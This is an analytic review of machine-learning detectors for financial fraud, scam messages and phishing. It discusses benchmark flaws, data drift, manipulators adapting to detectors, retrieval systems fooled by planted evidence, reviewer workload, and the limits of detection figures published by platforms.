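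Testing on reports that appeared after a model's training is safer. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* does this for ordinary errors, using more than 900 financial documents from 2025. Models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3 14B struggled, especially with the more complex cases, and fine-tuning helped the weaker models considerably. An error can go into a test as soon as someone finds or plants it, but a test of fraud in 2025 reports would have to wait years for most of its labels. By then, newer models might have been trained on the news coverage.

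### A test without honest passages

*AuditFraudBench*, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, looks more closely at how companies mislead. It covers 84 companies that file reports with the SEC and has three tasks:

- Profit source attribution (34 items): given the original and corrected figures, decide whether the managers' explanation of the results is right, and name the true cause.
- Misleading narrative detection (294 items): given only a passage from the report, decide whether it is misleading.
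- Fraud pattern classification (295 items): given a description of the misconduct, choose one of five types, such as revenue timing or expense deferral.

| Model | Profit source | Misleading narrative | Fraud pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 6.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1% | 5.8% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 100% | 6.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 97.1% | 24.5% | 50.5% |
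| Qwen3 32B | 100% | 5.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 97.1% | 9.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 4.1% | 50.5% |
| Same answer every time | 100% | 100% | 37% |

The last row shows the best score a program can get while ignoring the input. Every explanation in the profit task is wrong and every passage in the narrative task is misleading, because all of them come from enforcement cases. The narrative task therefore cannot measure false alarms. Qwen3 32B with reasoning flagged 72 of the 294 passages and GPT-5.5 flagged 12. Qwen may be better at detecting misleading prose, or it may just flag more passages whether or not they are misleading.

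Accuracy is a safer basis for comparing the models than the published F1 scores, which appear to have been calculated in two different ways. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3 8B both got 4.1 percent of the narratives right, yet their F1 scores are 0.039 and 0.078. For the GPT and DeepSeek models, F1 seems to be an average over both labels, including a zero for "not misleading", which never occurs. For the Qwen models, it probably covers only the "misleading" label, which doubles their scores.

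Many of the passages also contain little information that a model could use to detect fraud. The Tribune passage reports that revenue rose by 2 percent, or $131 million, and continues with fragments of a table of contents and a description of the company. It doesn't mention circulation. DeepSeek-V4-flash classified it as "not misleading", which is wrong according to the label but a reasonable reading of the text.

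Models sometimes flagged a passage for a reason unrelated to the fraud. Premier Financial Bancorp had hidden loan losses and recorded fictitious loans. Its passage gives total assets of $62 million but loans of $332 million, which is impossible. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged the passage for this mismatch, which has nothing to do with the scheme the SEC described.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 looks for false statements but doesn't check for omissions. Its explanations support this. For example, it accepted a passage from MQ Associates partly because the company admitted to growing more slowly than its market, which the model treated as a sign of balance. But every short passage leaves out nearly everything about a company, so a model that flagged omissions without access to the accounts would have to flag every passage. A fair test would include passages from similar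 honest companies and give the model enough of each filing to find the missing fact.

The profit task does supply corrected figures. The models scored perfectly on it, but their explanations are more informative than the scores. MQ Associates reported a $1.2 million profit for 2002 that turned out to be a $3.7 million loss, because it had set aside too little for bills it wouldn't collect in full. GPT-5.5 rejected the managers' account because the account covered growth from 1997 to 2000, which is a good reason, but the model didn't identify the accounting problem.

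Sorting frauds by type was also difficult for the models, even though the input describes the misconduct. GPT-5.5 correctly classified only about a third of the cases in which the main offence was a distorted narrative, and DeepSeek-V4-flash put all of them under revenue timing. Both models put Tribune under revenue timing, probably because the description includes "fictitious sales", which is also in the definition of that category. Some of these errors are debatable because the categories overlap. Sorting frauds by type would help someone organise known cases, but not find new ones.

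*AuditAgent* (2025) describes a system that searches across a company's reports for evidence of fraud, as an investigator would, guided by estimates of which accounts carry the most risk. On cases from the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the system found substantially more of the evidence than general-purpose agents did. This approach seems more promising than judging isolated paragraphs. Its value in practice would also depend on how much supposed evidence it finds against honest companies, which tests on enforcement cases alone can't measure.

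### When companies dodge the question

It is easier to notice that a company has left something out when someone has asked about it. China's two main stock exchanges run websites where investors put questions to listed companies. For *FinTruthQA*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 900,000 question-and-answer pairs from these sites. Annotators labelled 6,000 of the pairs, of which 5,502 contained a genuine question. Among the answers to those questions, 65 percent responded fully, 14 percent responded in part or were hard to judge, and 21 percent were unrelated to the question.

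Here fine-tuned models beat much larger general ones:

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FinBERT, further trained on the exchanges' text, then fine-tuned | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| FinBERT, fine-tuned | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4, untuned | 67.4% | 63.1% |
| o3, untuned, with reasoning | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5, untuned | 60.5% | 59.5% |

A model that always answered "responds fully" would score 63 percent on micro-F1, more than GPT-5. The gap between the best FinBERT and o3 shrinks from 14 points to 6 on macro-F1, which gives the two rarer labels as much weight as the most common one. GPT-4 overused the middle label, whose boundaries depend heavily on the annotators' judgment. FinBERT had thousands of examples from which to learn that judgment.

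Some features of the test probably favour the fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues split the data at random, so a company's standard replies can appear in both the training and test sets. Adding the company's name to the input made no real difference, but a model could still recognise the replies by their wording. They also corrected the labels for this task with a method based on confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to find likely mistakes. If they corrected the test labels too, as their description suggests, this may have removed some of the cases that are hardest for trained models.

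The text used for FinBERT's further training seems to have included the test questions and answers, without their labels. This can't have mattered much, since the training raised FinBERT's score by only about 2 points and lowered a large RoBERTa model's score by 4.

A detector like this could help a regulator find companies that habitually avoid questions, but it can't tell whether an answer is true. In one example, an investor asks how many shareholders a company has and the company replies 65,409. The answer gets the top score for relevance and would get the same score if the number were invented.

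## What happens to a detector when manipulators change their methods?

A detector usually catches fewer bad items when manipulators change their methods, and its score on an old test set doesn't show this decline. It is unknown how quickly detectors of fraudulent financial text decline. The closest measurements are for phishing links, scam web pages and political claims, where results range from a collapse in performance within three years to almost no loss.

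### Three ways the data can change

Let *x* be a text and *y* its label, either bad or clean. The training data come from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which we can split in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

New kinds of text change P(*x*) but not P(*y* | *x*). A fake notice from the tax office is a scam in any year, but a detector trained before such notices became common has had little chance to learn that. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares the vocabulary of a British collection from 2011 with that of an American one from 2024. The older scams promised cash and prize draws, while senders of the newer ones posed as the postal service or the tax authority. Some of that difference must be due to the change of country, so the comparison can't show how much is due to the 13 years between the collections.

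A new base rate changes P(*y*) but not P(*x* | *y*). During a cryptocurrency boom, fraudulent offers might grow from 1 to 5 percent of the posts on an investment forum, with each offer worded much as before. Recall and specificity stay the same, but precision changes. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, one BERT detector's precision is 99.2 percent when half of all messages are spam and 86.4 percent when 5 percent are. This is the mildest of the three changes because the detector still ranks texts correctly, so the operator only has to rescale its scores.

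The link between wording and fraud changes when P(*y* | *x*) changes for some texts but not others. The headline about a 90-day tariff pause was false on 7 April 2025, but a nearly identical one was true two days later, when President Trump announced such a pause. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from health news, where a report that the country was in a peak period for respiratory infections was labelled real in 2021 and fake in 2023. More training examples from the earlier period would only make the detector more confident in an outdated answer.

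P(*x*) and P(*y* | *x*) often change together. Fernando and Komninos (2026) note in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* that when both change, a detector's error can rise, fall or stay the same.

### When the manipulator reacts to the detector

All three changes could happen even if fraudsters knew nothing about detectors. But fraudsters also change their texts in response to detectors. Suppose a share *r* of readers would reply to a scam message that reached them, and the detector blocks a share *f* of the copies. The scammer then gets *r* × (1 − *f*) replies per message sent.

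| Pitch | Replies if delivered | Blocked | Replies per 10,000 sent, no detector | Replies per 10,000 sent, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 95% | 200 | 10 |
| New | 0.5% | 50% | 50 | 25 |

In this made-up case, scammers have no reason to use the new pitch until a detector is introduced. The new pitch then earns two and a half times as much as the familiar one, so they switch to it. They can do this without knowing anything about the model, just by dropping pitches that stop making money. As they do, P(*x* | bad) drifts towards whatever the detector misses.

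In this example, recall falls from 95 to 50 percent, but the detector is still worth having because it has forced the scammers to use a much weaker pitch, and 25 people reply instead of 200.

But manipulators can sometimes evade a detector without making the message less persuasive. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* also covers alterations that don't change how a message looks on the recipient's screen. Three spam-filtering phone apps caught between 79 and 90 percent of the original spam messages, but only 40 to 43 percent after one such alteration.

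Managers who write misleading company reports can react too, but probably more slowly. They publish one annual report a year, and they may wait years to learn from an enforcement case what gave another company away.

### A fall that a fixed test doesn't show

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of bad items that use known tactics and 50 percent of those that use new ones. If new tactics make up a share *s* of all bad items, then

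overall recall = (1 − *s*) × 0.95 + *s* × 0.50 = 0.95 − 0.45*s*

| Share of new tactics | Overall recall | Missed per 1,000 bad items |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 50 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 95 |
| 30% | 81.5% | 185 |
| 60% | 68% | 320 |

As the share of new tactics rises from 10 to 60 percent, the same detector misses more than three times as many cases. A test set collected when the share was 10 percent will still give a recall of 90.5 percent, because its mix of tactics never changes.

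The operator may not notice the decline from the number of alarms either. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 of 100,000 items are bad, and the detector wrongly flags 3,663 of the clean ones. With these figures, it raises 4,568 alarms at the start and 4,343 at the end, a 5 percent drop that the operator could easily mistake for ordinary week-to-week variation.

Malware researchers have measured something very similar. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a classifier was trained on three months of malicious and harmless programs and then tested on each later month separately. Malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3 to 18 percent of a month's total. The classifier caught between 70 and 96 percent of this new malware, depending on the month, compared with 97 to 99 percent of the known families. The area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.9986,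 so that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. The false positive rate was more informative, since a threshold meant to flag 0.1 percent of harmless programs flagged 0.35 percent in one month and 0.62 percent in another.

Detection performance falls further on new types of scam in *ORACLE* (2026), which describes a system that looks for scams in a record of the apps a person uses rather than in text. Its developers left three types of scam out of the training data, including fake customer service and fake shopping. The system detected 48.7 percent of scams of those types, compared with 64.2 percent of the types it was trained on, and its false alarm rate rose from 13.9 to 22.4 percent. An unfamiliar mix of scams may also partly explain why the BERT model that Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned did much worse on a security company's messages than on public ones.

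### What a random split hid in financial news

A random split lets a model train on texts from the same weeks as its test texts. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*, an audit by Xue, Guesmi and colleagues published in August 2026, measured how much this matters for financial news. Each model in the audit read a news item about a listed company and predicted whether the company's shares would rise or fall over the next trading day; none was trying to detect fraud.

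The team had 49,799 articles, most from 2025. For the time-ordered test, they trained on articles from before April 2025, used April and May for validation, and tested on articles from June onwards. For the random test, they shuffled the articles before splitting them. They divided the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from the random split by the MCC from the time-ordered split. A ratio of 1 would mean that shuffling made no difference.

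| Model | MCC, random | MCC, time-ordered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT with frozen weights, logistic regression on top | 0.068 | 0.060 | 1.1 |
| FinBERT with frozen weights, random forest on top | 0.154 | 0.051 | 3.0 |
| FinBERT, fine-tuned | 0.174 | 0.064 | 2.7 |
| FinBERT, fine-tuned, equal data sizes | 0.112 | 0.064 | 1.75 |
| Word frequencies and metadata, gradient boosting | 0.076 | 0.012 | 6.5 |

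Fine-tuning this encoder therefore raised the ratio from 1.1 to 2.7, but the 2.7 is too high because the two splits used different amounts of training data. The random split trained on 70 percent of the articles, or about 34,900, while the time-ordered split trained on 21,654. With equal amounts of training data, the ratio after fine-tuning was 1.75.

Fine-tuning raised FinBERT's score by about two-thirds on equal-sized random splits, from 0.068 to 0.112. The score rose only from 0.060 to 0.064 in the time-ordered test, a gain smaller than the usual variation between training runs. Nearly all of the gain on random splits came from patterns that no longer held a few months later.

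Xue and colleagues warn against reading too much into the ratio when the time-ordered score is close to zero. On a second news collection, a random forest had a ratio of 28.9 only because its time-ordered MCC was 0.001.

They suggest several sources for the inflated scores, including near-duplicate articles, overlapping periods of price changes, and market conditions that a model can memorise. For example, one of their simpler models used only news of mergers and acquisitions, and the word it linked most strongly with rising prices was "december", because a cluster of deals closed in late 2024. That link would not help the model assess an article from July.

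Applying the figure of 1.75 to fraud detectors would be wrong. Price moves are close to unpredictable (an MCC of 0.06 corresponds to about 53 percent accuracy when rises and falls are equally common), so a small leak can produce a large ratio. The signs of a scam are stronger and probably last longer. But messages from one scam campaign also tend to appear at about the same time, look alike and have the same label, so a random split could inflate a fraud detector's score in the same way. The audit is good evidence that a fine-tuned financial model's score can be inflated like this, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for fraud.

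Even the time-ordered test was fairly easy, since the test period began only two months after the training period ended. A detector trained once and used for two years would face much more change.

### Scams reworded by a language model

A manipulator no longer needs much skill to change the wording of a scam. Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, collected 530 scam messages and 544 honest ones, and used GPT-4 to produce 126 reworded scams. They gave three models a few worked examples in the prompt and asked them to find the scams.

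| Model | Recall, original scams | Recall, reworded scams | Recall, reworded scams, with reworded examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 70% | 73% |

Rewording lowered recall by 13 to 15 points in all three models. Replacing the ordinary examples in the prompt with reworded ones recovered 10 points for two of them. Llama gained only 3 points and raised more false alarms, so its accuracy fell from 62 to 59 percent.

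The sizes of these drops are uncertain. There were only 126 reworded scams, so each recall figure for them has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B also have identical scores on the original scams for all four published measures, which may be a copying error. All three models are old and were small or cheap for their time, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

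Chang and colleagues measured the fall in *f*, but they don't report how *r* changed, that is, whether the reworded messages would still fool people. Victims may not respond to a scam that has been reworded enough to evade a detector, in which case the detector has helped prevent fraud even though it missed the message.

There is little doubt, however, that detectors get worse when manipulators change their methods. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025), every detector tested, whether an older classifier or a language model, did worse on phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them.

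*Scam Shield*, from largely the same team as the 2024 study, describes an attempt to recover the lost performance. The team expanded 5,000 messages to 20,000, divided equally among ordinary scams, reworded scams and honest messages. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on these messages, training 8.4 million added weights, or 0.1 percent of the total. They then combined the fine-tuned model with four small classifiers of older types. If all four give a message the same label, the system uses that label. Otherwise, it uses the label from the fine-tuned Llama.

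| System, on the 2024 test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned, with examples | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned Llama plus the vote | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

With the vote, recall returned to 85 percent, the same as the untuned model's recall on the original scams. Most of the rise in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, though, since precision rose by 44 points and recall by 12. The vote also cut the average time per message from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds, because only disputed messages went to the slow model. The full system caught 97 percent of finance scams and 98 percent of loan scams, but still only 77 percent of lottery scams and 73 percent of romance scams.

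The result from one of the four small classifiers gives reason to doubt that the system learned anything general about reworded scams. This nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training messages most similar to a new message and copies their label, reached an accuracy of 0.86 on its own, practically the same as the fine-tuned Llama. Such a simple method can do that well only if the test messages closely resemble the training messages. They probably did, because both sets came from the same public sources, and GPT-4 or a similar program had reworded the scams in both under nearly identical instructions. *Scam Shield* doesn't mention removing messages that appear in both sets.

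### Does training on one kind of rewording help against another?

Training a detector on one kind of manipulation helps it somewhat to detect another, and helps more when the two kinds are similar. *Scam Shield* doesn't show how a detector handles a new method of rewording, because its training and test scams were reworded in the same way. The method does seem to matter. In a review of phishing written by language models, also titled *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that detectors gave significantly different results when the same 1,600 messages were reworded in three ways. Changing the model that did the writing also made a significant difference.

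The best direct test is in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, although it covers small alterations to characters and words, not whole messages rewritten by a language model. The researchers trained one BERT detector on every alteration in the study and another on only two, then compared them on alterations the second had never seen.

The second detector was never more than 2.3 points behind the first on five alterations that resembled its training. The paper treats this as nearly perfect transfer, but the training could have added little, because a BERT detector without such training already caught between 94 and 97 percent of the messages with those alterations.

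An alteration that works on the encoding of the characters was a harder test:

| BERT detector | Recall on the unfamiliar alteration |
|---|---|
| No training on altered messages | 41.3% |
| Trained on two other alterations | 79.7% |
| Trained on all alterations, including this one | 99.5% |

Training on the two other alterations therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit of training on the right one. The detector still let one message in five through, and a spammer who found the gap could use it for every message.

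Combining the partly trained BERT with two weaker models improved or worsened detection, depending on the voting rule. When a single vote was enough to flag a message, the group caught about 90 percent of messages with the unfamiliar alteration but raised more false alarms. When a majority had to agree, the group caught 49 percent, far fewer than BERT did alone, because the two weaker models outvoted BERT.

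Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for financial fraud. It would mean training a detector on scams reworded by one language model, then testing it on scams reworded by another model under different instructions.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) defines temporal bias as training on items newer than the test items, and lists it as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. *It's about Time* (2023) compares random and time-ordered splits for online rumour detectors. Every model scored higher with the random splits, by about 50 percent on two collections with hundreds of posts and about 10 percent on larger ones.

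Fernando and Komninos come closest to measuring a decline by year. They trained a random forest to recognise phishing from features of web addresses, using about 10,000 addresses from each of four collections. These are the shares of phishing addresses it found:

| Trained on | Same year | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | – | 75.9% | 68.1% |
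| 2021 | 78.4% | – | – | 68.9% |

The 2016 detector lost 30 points by 2019, and its false positive rate nearly doubled, from 10.8 to 21.4 percent. But it did better on 2021 addresses than on 2019 ones, so it didn't lose accuracy steadily each year. Later addresses may also be harder for any detector, so it's fairer to compare old and new detectors on the same addresses. On the 2021 addresses, the detector trained that year found 78.4 percent, the 2019 detector found 75.9 percent and the 2016 detector found 65.9 percent. The two-year-old detector was only 2.5 points behind the new one, and the five-year-old detector was 12.5 points behind.

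Differences between the collections probably explain much of the rest. Fernando and Komninos also trained on the earlier part of each of three other collections, which cover one to three years each, and tested on the later part. In these tests the random forest found between 94 and 97 percent of the phishing addresses. Those periods are shorter, but the contrast suggests that a change of source reduced detection more than the passage of time did.

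Two other studies had opposite results. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) tested models on false claims by Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, training them on earlier months and testing them on the next. Macro-F1 fell in the second half of 2022, even for models trained on all the previous months. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector that examines images of web pages for signs of manipulation. It caught 97.8 percent of attacks collected well after its training data, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The harmless pages in that test came from the original collection, so the test didn't measure whether newer harmless pages would cause more false positives.

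A detector that checks claims against evidence needs dated evidence as well as claims sorted by date. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports that a detector had a macro-F1 of 0.782 on 2,513 claims when it received only documents published before each claim, and 0.844 when later documents were added. The researchers found no earlier evidence for 54 percent of the claims, which is usual when checking a new rumour. Hindsight can also come from what the language model learned in training, as it can with old accounting scandals.

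No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much accuracy a detector of scam messages or false financial claims loses from one year to the next. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained their detectors of cryptocurrency pumps on older Telegram messages and tested them on newer ones, but a single later period can't show a trend. The BERT detector in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* did well on scam texts from 2024, but its training messages ran up to the same year, so it wasn't tested on messages from a later period.

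Some existing datasets include the necessary data. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) uses 43,741 real text messages, each with the time it was sent. One of its models also uses the sender's earlier messages. However, the paper leaves a comparison of its models on a single time-ordered split for future work.

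## How can a detector be kept useful once it is in use?

An operator can retrain a detector on recent cases, have it look up current information before classifying content, or have people check its alarms. Retraining is slow, and the easiest data to collect leave out the scams that the detector missed. Looking up information is faster, but a fraudster can plant false evidence for the detector to find. Human review corrects many mistakes, but the workload depends mainly on the number of false alarms. The companies that run the largest detectors publish how much they block, which isn't enough to show how accurate the detectors are.

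### Where new labels come from

New labels come from users who report scams, reviewers who check alarms, honest senders who appeal, and banks and police who hear from victims. A user can report a suspicious text within a minute, while the accounting frauds in Amin and Aßenmacher's data came to light an average of 3.5 years after they ended. Weekly retraining could therefore help a detector of scam messages but would do little for a detector of accounting fraud. But if labels for scam messages take 14 days to arrive and a campaign lasts 10, the detector cannot be retrained on that campaign until it is over, and the retraining then helps only if the next campaign is similar.

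User reports are useful only if the platform handles them properly. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these, according to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025). Wrongly rejecting a report can do more harm than ignoring it, because the reported message could enter the training data labelled as honest.

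Labels also depend on the operator's rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke the platform's policies. The rest included promotions for fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people posing as large technology companies. A detector trained on labels based on such rules would learn to let these scams through. Its measured recall wouldn't fall, because the scams would be labeled clean in the test data too.

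Appeals can reveal false alarms, but only if the decision on the appeal is independent of the original mistake. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people who appeal a wrongful ban often find that another AI system handles the appeal. If that system has the same weakness as the first, it will confirm the mistake and produce another wrong label.

### Flagged items hide the misses

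If reviewers check only flagged items, they see true and false positives but none of the scams the detector missed. Operators can use the reviewed items to calculate precision, but not recall, and retraining on those items gives the detector no examples of missed scams.

Take the earlier example of a detector that catches 95 percent of familiar scams and half of new ones, and suppose that 300 of 1,000 scams use a new tactic:

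| | Arrived | Flagged and reviewed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tactics | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| New tactic | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| New tactic's share | 30% | 18% | 81% |

The new tactic makes up 30 percent of the scams but only 18 percent of those available for retraining. If the detector had caught just 5 percent of the new scams, they would have made up about 2 percent of those available. The worse a detector is at recognising a tactic, the fewer examples of it the detector gets to learn from. Giving an "honest" label to everything the detector let through would be worse still, because half of the examples of the new tactic would then be mislabelled.

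Operators can find misses by also checking a random sample of the items that passed. This takes patience. If these 1,000 scams were among 100,000 messages, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 passed messages would be scams. It's more efficient to sample heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold, and lightly elsewhere. If reviewers check item *i* with probability *π*ᵢ, then

estimated misses = Σ 1/*π*ᵢ, summed over the scams they find

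A scam found in a group sampled at 10 percent counts as 10 missed scams, and one found in a group sampled at 1 percent counts as 100. The estimate is right on average, but a single scam found in the second group can change it a lot.

### Losing older skills

When an operator retrains a model only on new cases, the loss does not penalise errors on old ones, so the updates can change weights that the model needs to recognise older scams. Something similar may have happened to FMDLlama, which judged claims about company reports less accurately than an untuned Llama model did.

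The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new:

loss = (1 − λ) × loss on new examples + λ × loss on old examples

A larger λ protects older skills but slows the learning of new ones. The loss of older skills can be small. In the student phishing project, retraining on a more balanced mix lowered the detector's score on its ordinary test set by less than a point. Adding reworded scams to the mix can also help, though less against kinds of rewording that the detector hasn't seen.

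Before replacing a detector, an operator should compare the old and new versions on a separate test for each type of scam. If the detector was fine-tuned with LoRA, the operator can also keep the previous LoRA matrices and switch back if the new version performs badly.

### Looking up current evidence

In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents for those most relevant to a text and adds them to the model's prompt. The model doesn't need retraining, so a scam confirmed in the morning can influence decisions that afternoon.

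*LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, January 2026) describes a detector of this kind. A language model first extracts a message's intent, tone, urgency and requested actions. The system uses these to search a store of confirmed scams, company policies and reference material, then gives the results to the model, which returns a scam score and an explanation. In the experiment, which used ChatGPT-4, the store contained confirmed scam messages labelled with warning signs.

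| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messages called scams | 17.2% | 3.5% |
| Scams missed | 7.3% | 5.8% |

The fall in false alarms is large, but the fall in misses could be chance. Chan and Chan don't give the number of test messages. If there were 500 scams, the margin of error would be about 2 points.

The test scams were also synthetic. Chan and Chan based them on data from BothBosu, whose generated phone calls other detectors had classified almost perfectly. The published samples from the store look like filled-in templates. Two differ only in their closing tag, "(No reply)" versus "(System alert)", and many contain the placeholder "[FAKE LINK]". If the test scams came from similar templates, the search would have found near-copies of them, and any such placeholder would have revealed that the message was a scam.

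Chan and Chan think false alarms fell because comparing messages with confirmed scams corrected ChatGPT-4's tendency to flag too readily. If so, the detector clears an honest message partly because nothing in the store of confirmed scams resembles it. It might clear a new type of scam for the same reason. Chan and Chan acknowledge that the system needs testing on new tactics. A simple first test would be to remove one category of scam from the store and measure how many scams of that category the detector still catches.

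Retrieval can also supply facts for checking a claim, as in the search-based entry to the COLING challenge. That works only if someone has already published the relevant fact and the search finds it.

### When a fraudster plants the evidence

A 2026 criminal case illustrates how a fraudster can mislead a system that relies on search. US prosecutors accuse a man of posing as a San Francisco 49ers football player while a partner posed as his financial adviser. Cohen (2026), in *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor*, reports that at least 26 women lost more than $1.3 million. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that the man really played for the team, because of what he had posted about himself on social media. Investigators also got such results in January 2026. They found that he had bought followers, likes or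 views as well.

These general search tools were not set up to detect fraud, but a fraud detector that searched the same web pages would have found the same false evidence and might have rated him as more trustworthy because of it.

It is a mistake to count copies of one person's story as independent confirmation. Suppose a social media profile is three times as likely to exist if a man plays for a team as if he doesn't. Three equally strong, independent sources would multiply the odds that he plays for the team by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If he created all three himself, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the first may be weak evidence too.

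A better detector would prioritize sources that the suspect can't edit. The 49ers publish their roster, and the supposed adviser was missing from both BrokerCheck, the US brokerage industry's public register, and the SEC's adviser database. Checking a register would have exposed that part of the story. It wouldn't catch someone who used a real adviser's name, so the detector would also need to compare contact details.

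The store of known scams needs protection too. If anyone can add to it, a dishonest business could report a competitor's genuine messages as scams, and the detector would start to flag them.

### How many reviewers does a detector need?

With base rate *b*, recall *R* and specificity *S* as before, a detector that screens *N* messages a day gives people this many alarms to check:

alarms per day = *N* × [*bR* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *S*)]

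The table applies Chan and Chan's error rates to 100,000 messages a day, on the assumption that each alarm takes two minutes to check and each reviewer spends six hours a day checking.

| Detector | Base rate | Scams caught | False alarms | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 1% | 927 | 17,028 | 599 | 100 |
| With retrieval | 1% | 942 | 3,465 | 147 | 25 |
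| With retrieval | 0.1% | 94 | 3,497 | 120 | 20 |

If the error rates were the same on real messages, retrieval would save the work of 75 people while catching slightly more scams. When scams are ten times rarer, as in the last row, the workload falls by only about a fifth, because most of the work is clearing honest messages.

An operator with ten reviewers could check 1,800 of the 4,407 alarms that the detector with retrieval raises each day at a base rate of 1 percent. The backlog would grow by 2,607 a day and after a week would equal ten days' work. Using two thresholds would be better. The system would block the highest-scoring messages automatically, send the next group to reviewers and let the rest through. However, the operator would have to accept some mistakes that nobody checks.

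Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 95 percent of scams and 95 percent of honest messages correctly, they will confirm 895 of the 942 scams and wrongly confirm 173 honest messages as scams. Precision would rise from 21 to 84 percent, but 47 more scams would be missed. The real gain would probably be smaller, because messages that the detector misclassifies are likely to be hard for people to judge too.

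### Scam warnings on phones

Google's Scam Detection feature for Android phones, one of the most widely available detectors of this kind, warns people during a call if the conversation follows a suspicious pattern, and gives similar warnings about text messages. It runs on the phone, using a small version of Google's Gemini model. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, from March 2025, says that the call feature was off by default and that the phone neither stored the audio nor sent it to Google. By 2026, the call feature was available on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the US, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*.

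Keeping call data on the phone protects people's privacy but makes the detector harder to improve. Google can't review calls to find scams the model missed, so it presumably has to rely on users' reports and test conversations. It has more freedom with text messages. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Google may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages to detect spam and use the resulting signals for training.

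Android also has protections that don't depend on recognising a scam. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the December 2026 update prevents people from turning on developer options, a menu of advanced settings, during a call with an unknown contact. A scammer can't get around this by rewording the pitch. However, it also blocks the occasional honest caller with a good reason to ask for the change, and it doesn't stop a victim from sending money.

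Google says the feature is helping millions of users, but these announcements don't include the error rates that would show how well the warnings work. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, cite an evaluation that ranked Android's built-in scam protection highest, but even the best phone in a comparison could miss many scams.

### What advertising companies count

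Advertising platforms screen far more content than any research dataset contains. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, according to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*. These figures are impressive, but they mostly count what the systems caught:

| Published figure | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Google: billions of suspicious text messages blocked each month | scams that got through, and honest messages blocked |
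| Google: 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed in 2025 | bad ads that nobody detected, and honest ads blocked |
| Google: incorrect advertiser suspensions down by 80 percent | how many there were in either year |
| Meta: 134 million pieces of scam ad content removed in 2025, as of November | scam ads that stayed up |
| Meta: user reports of scam ads down by 58 percent over 18 months | scams that users didn't recognise or didn't bother to report |

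The text message figure comes from Google's *3 ways Android keeps you and your device safe*, and the Meta figures come from the company's spokesman, Andy Stone, in Horwitz's report.

Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* states that its systems caught over 99 percent of policy-violating ads before they ran. According to the safety report, this is a share of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed, so it isn't recall, which would also count the bad ads Google missed. If another 2 billion bad ads had run unnoticed, the figure would still be 99 percent, but recall would be at most 8.3/10.3, or 81 percent. The rate for scams alone could also be quite different, because Google linked only 602 million of the 8.3 billion ads, about 7 percent, to scams.

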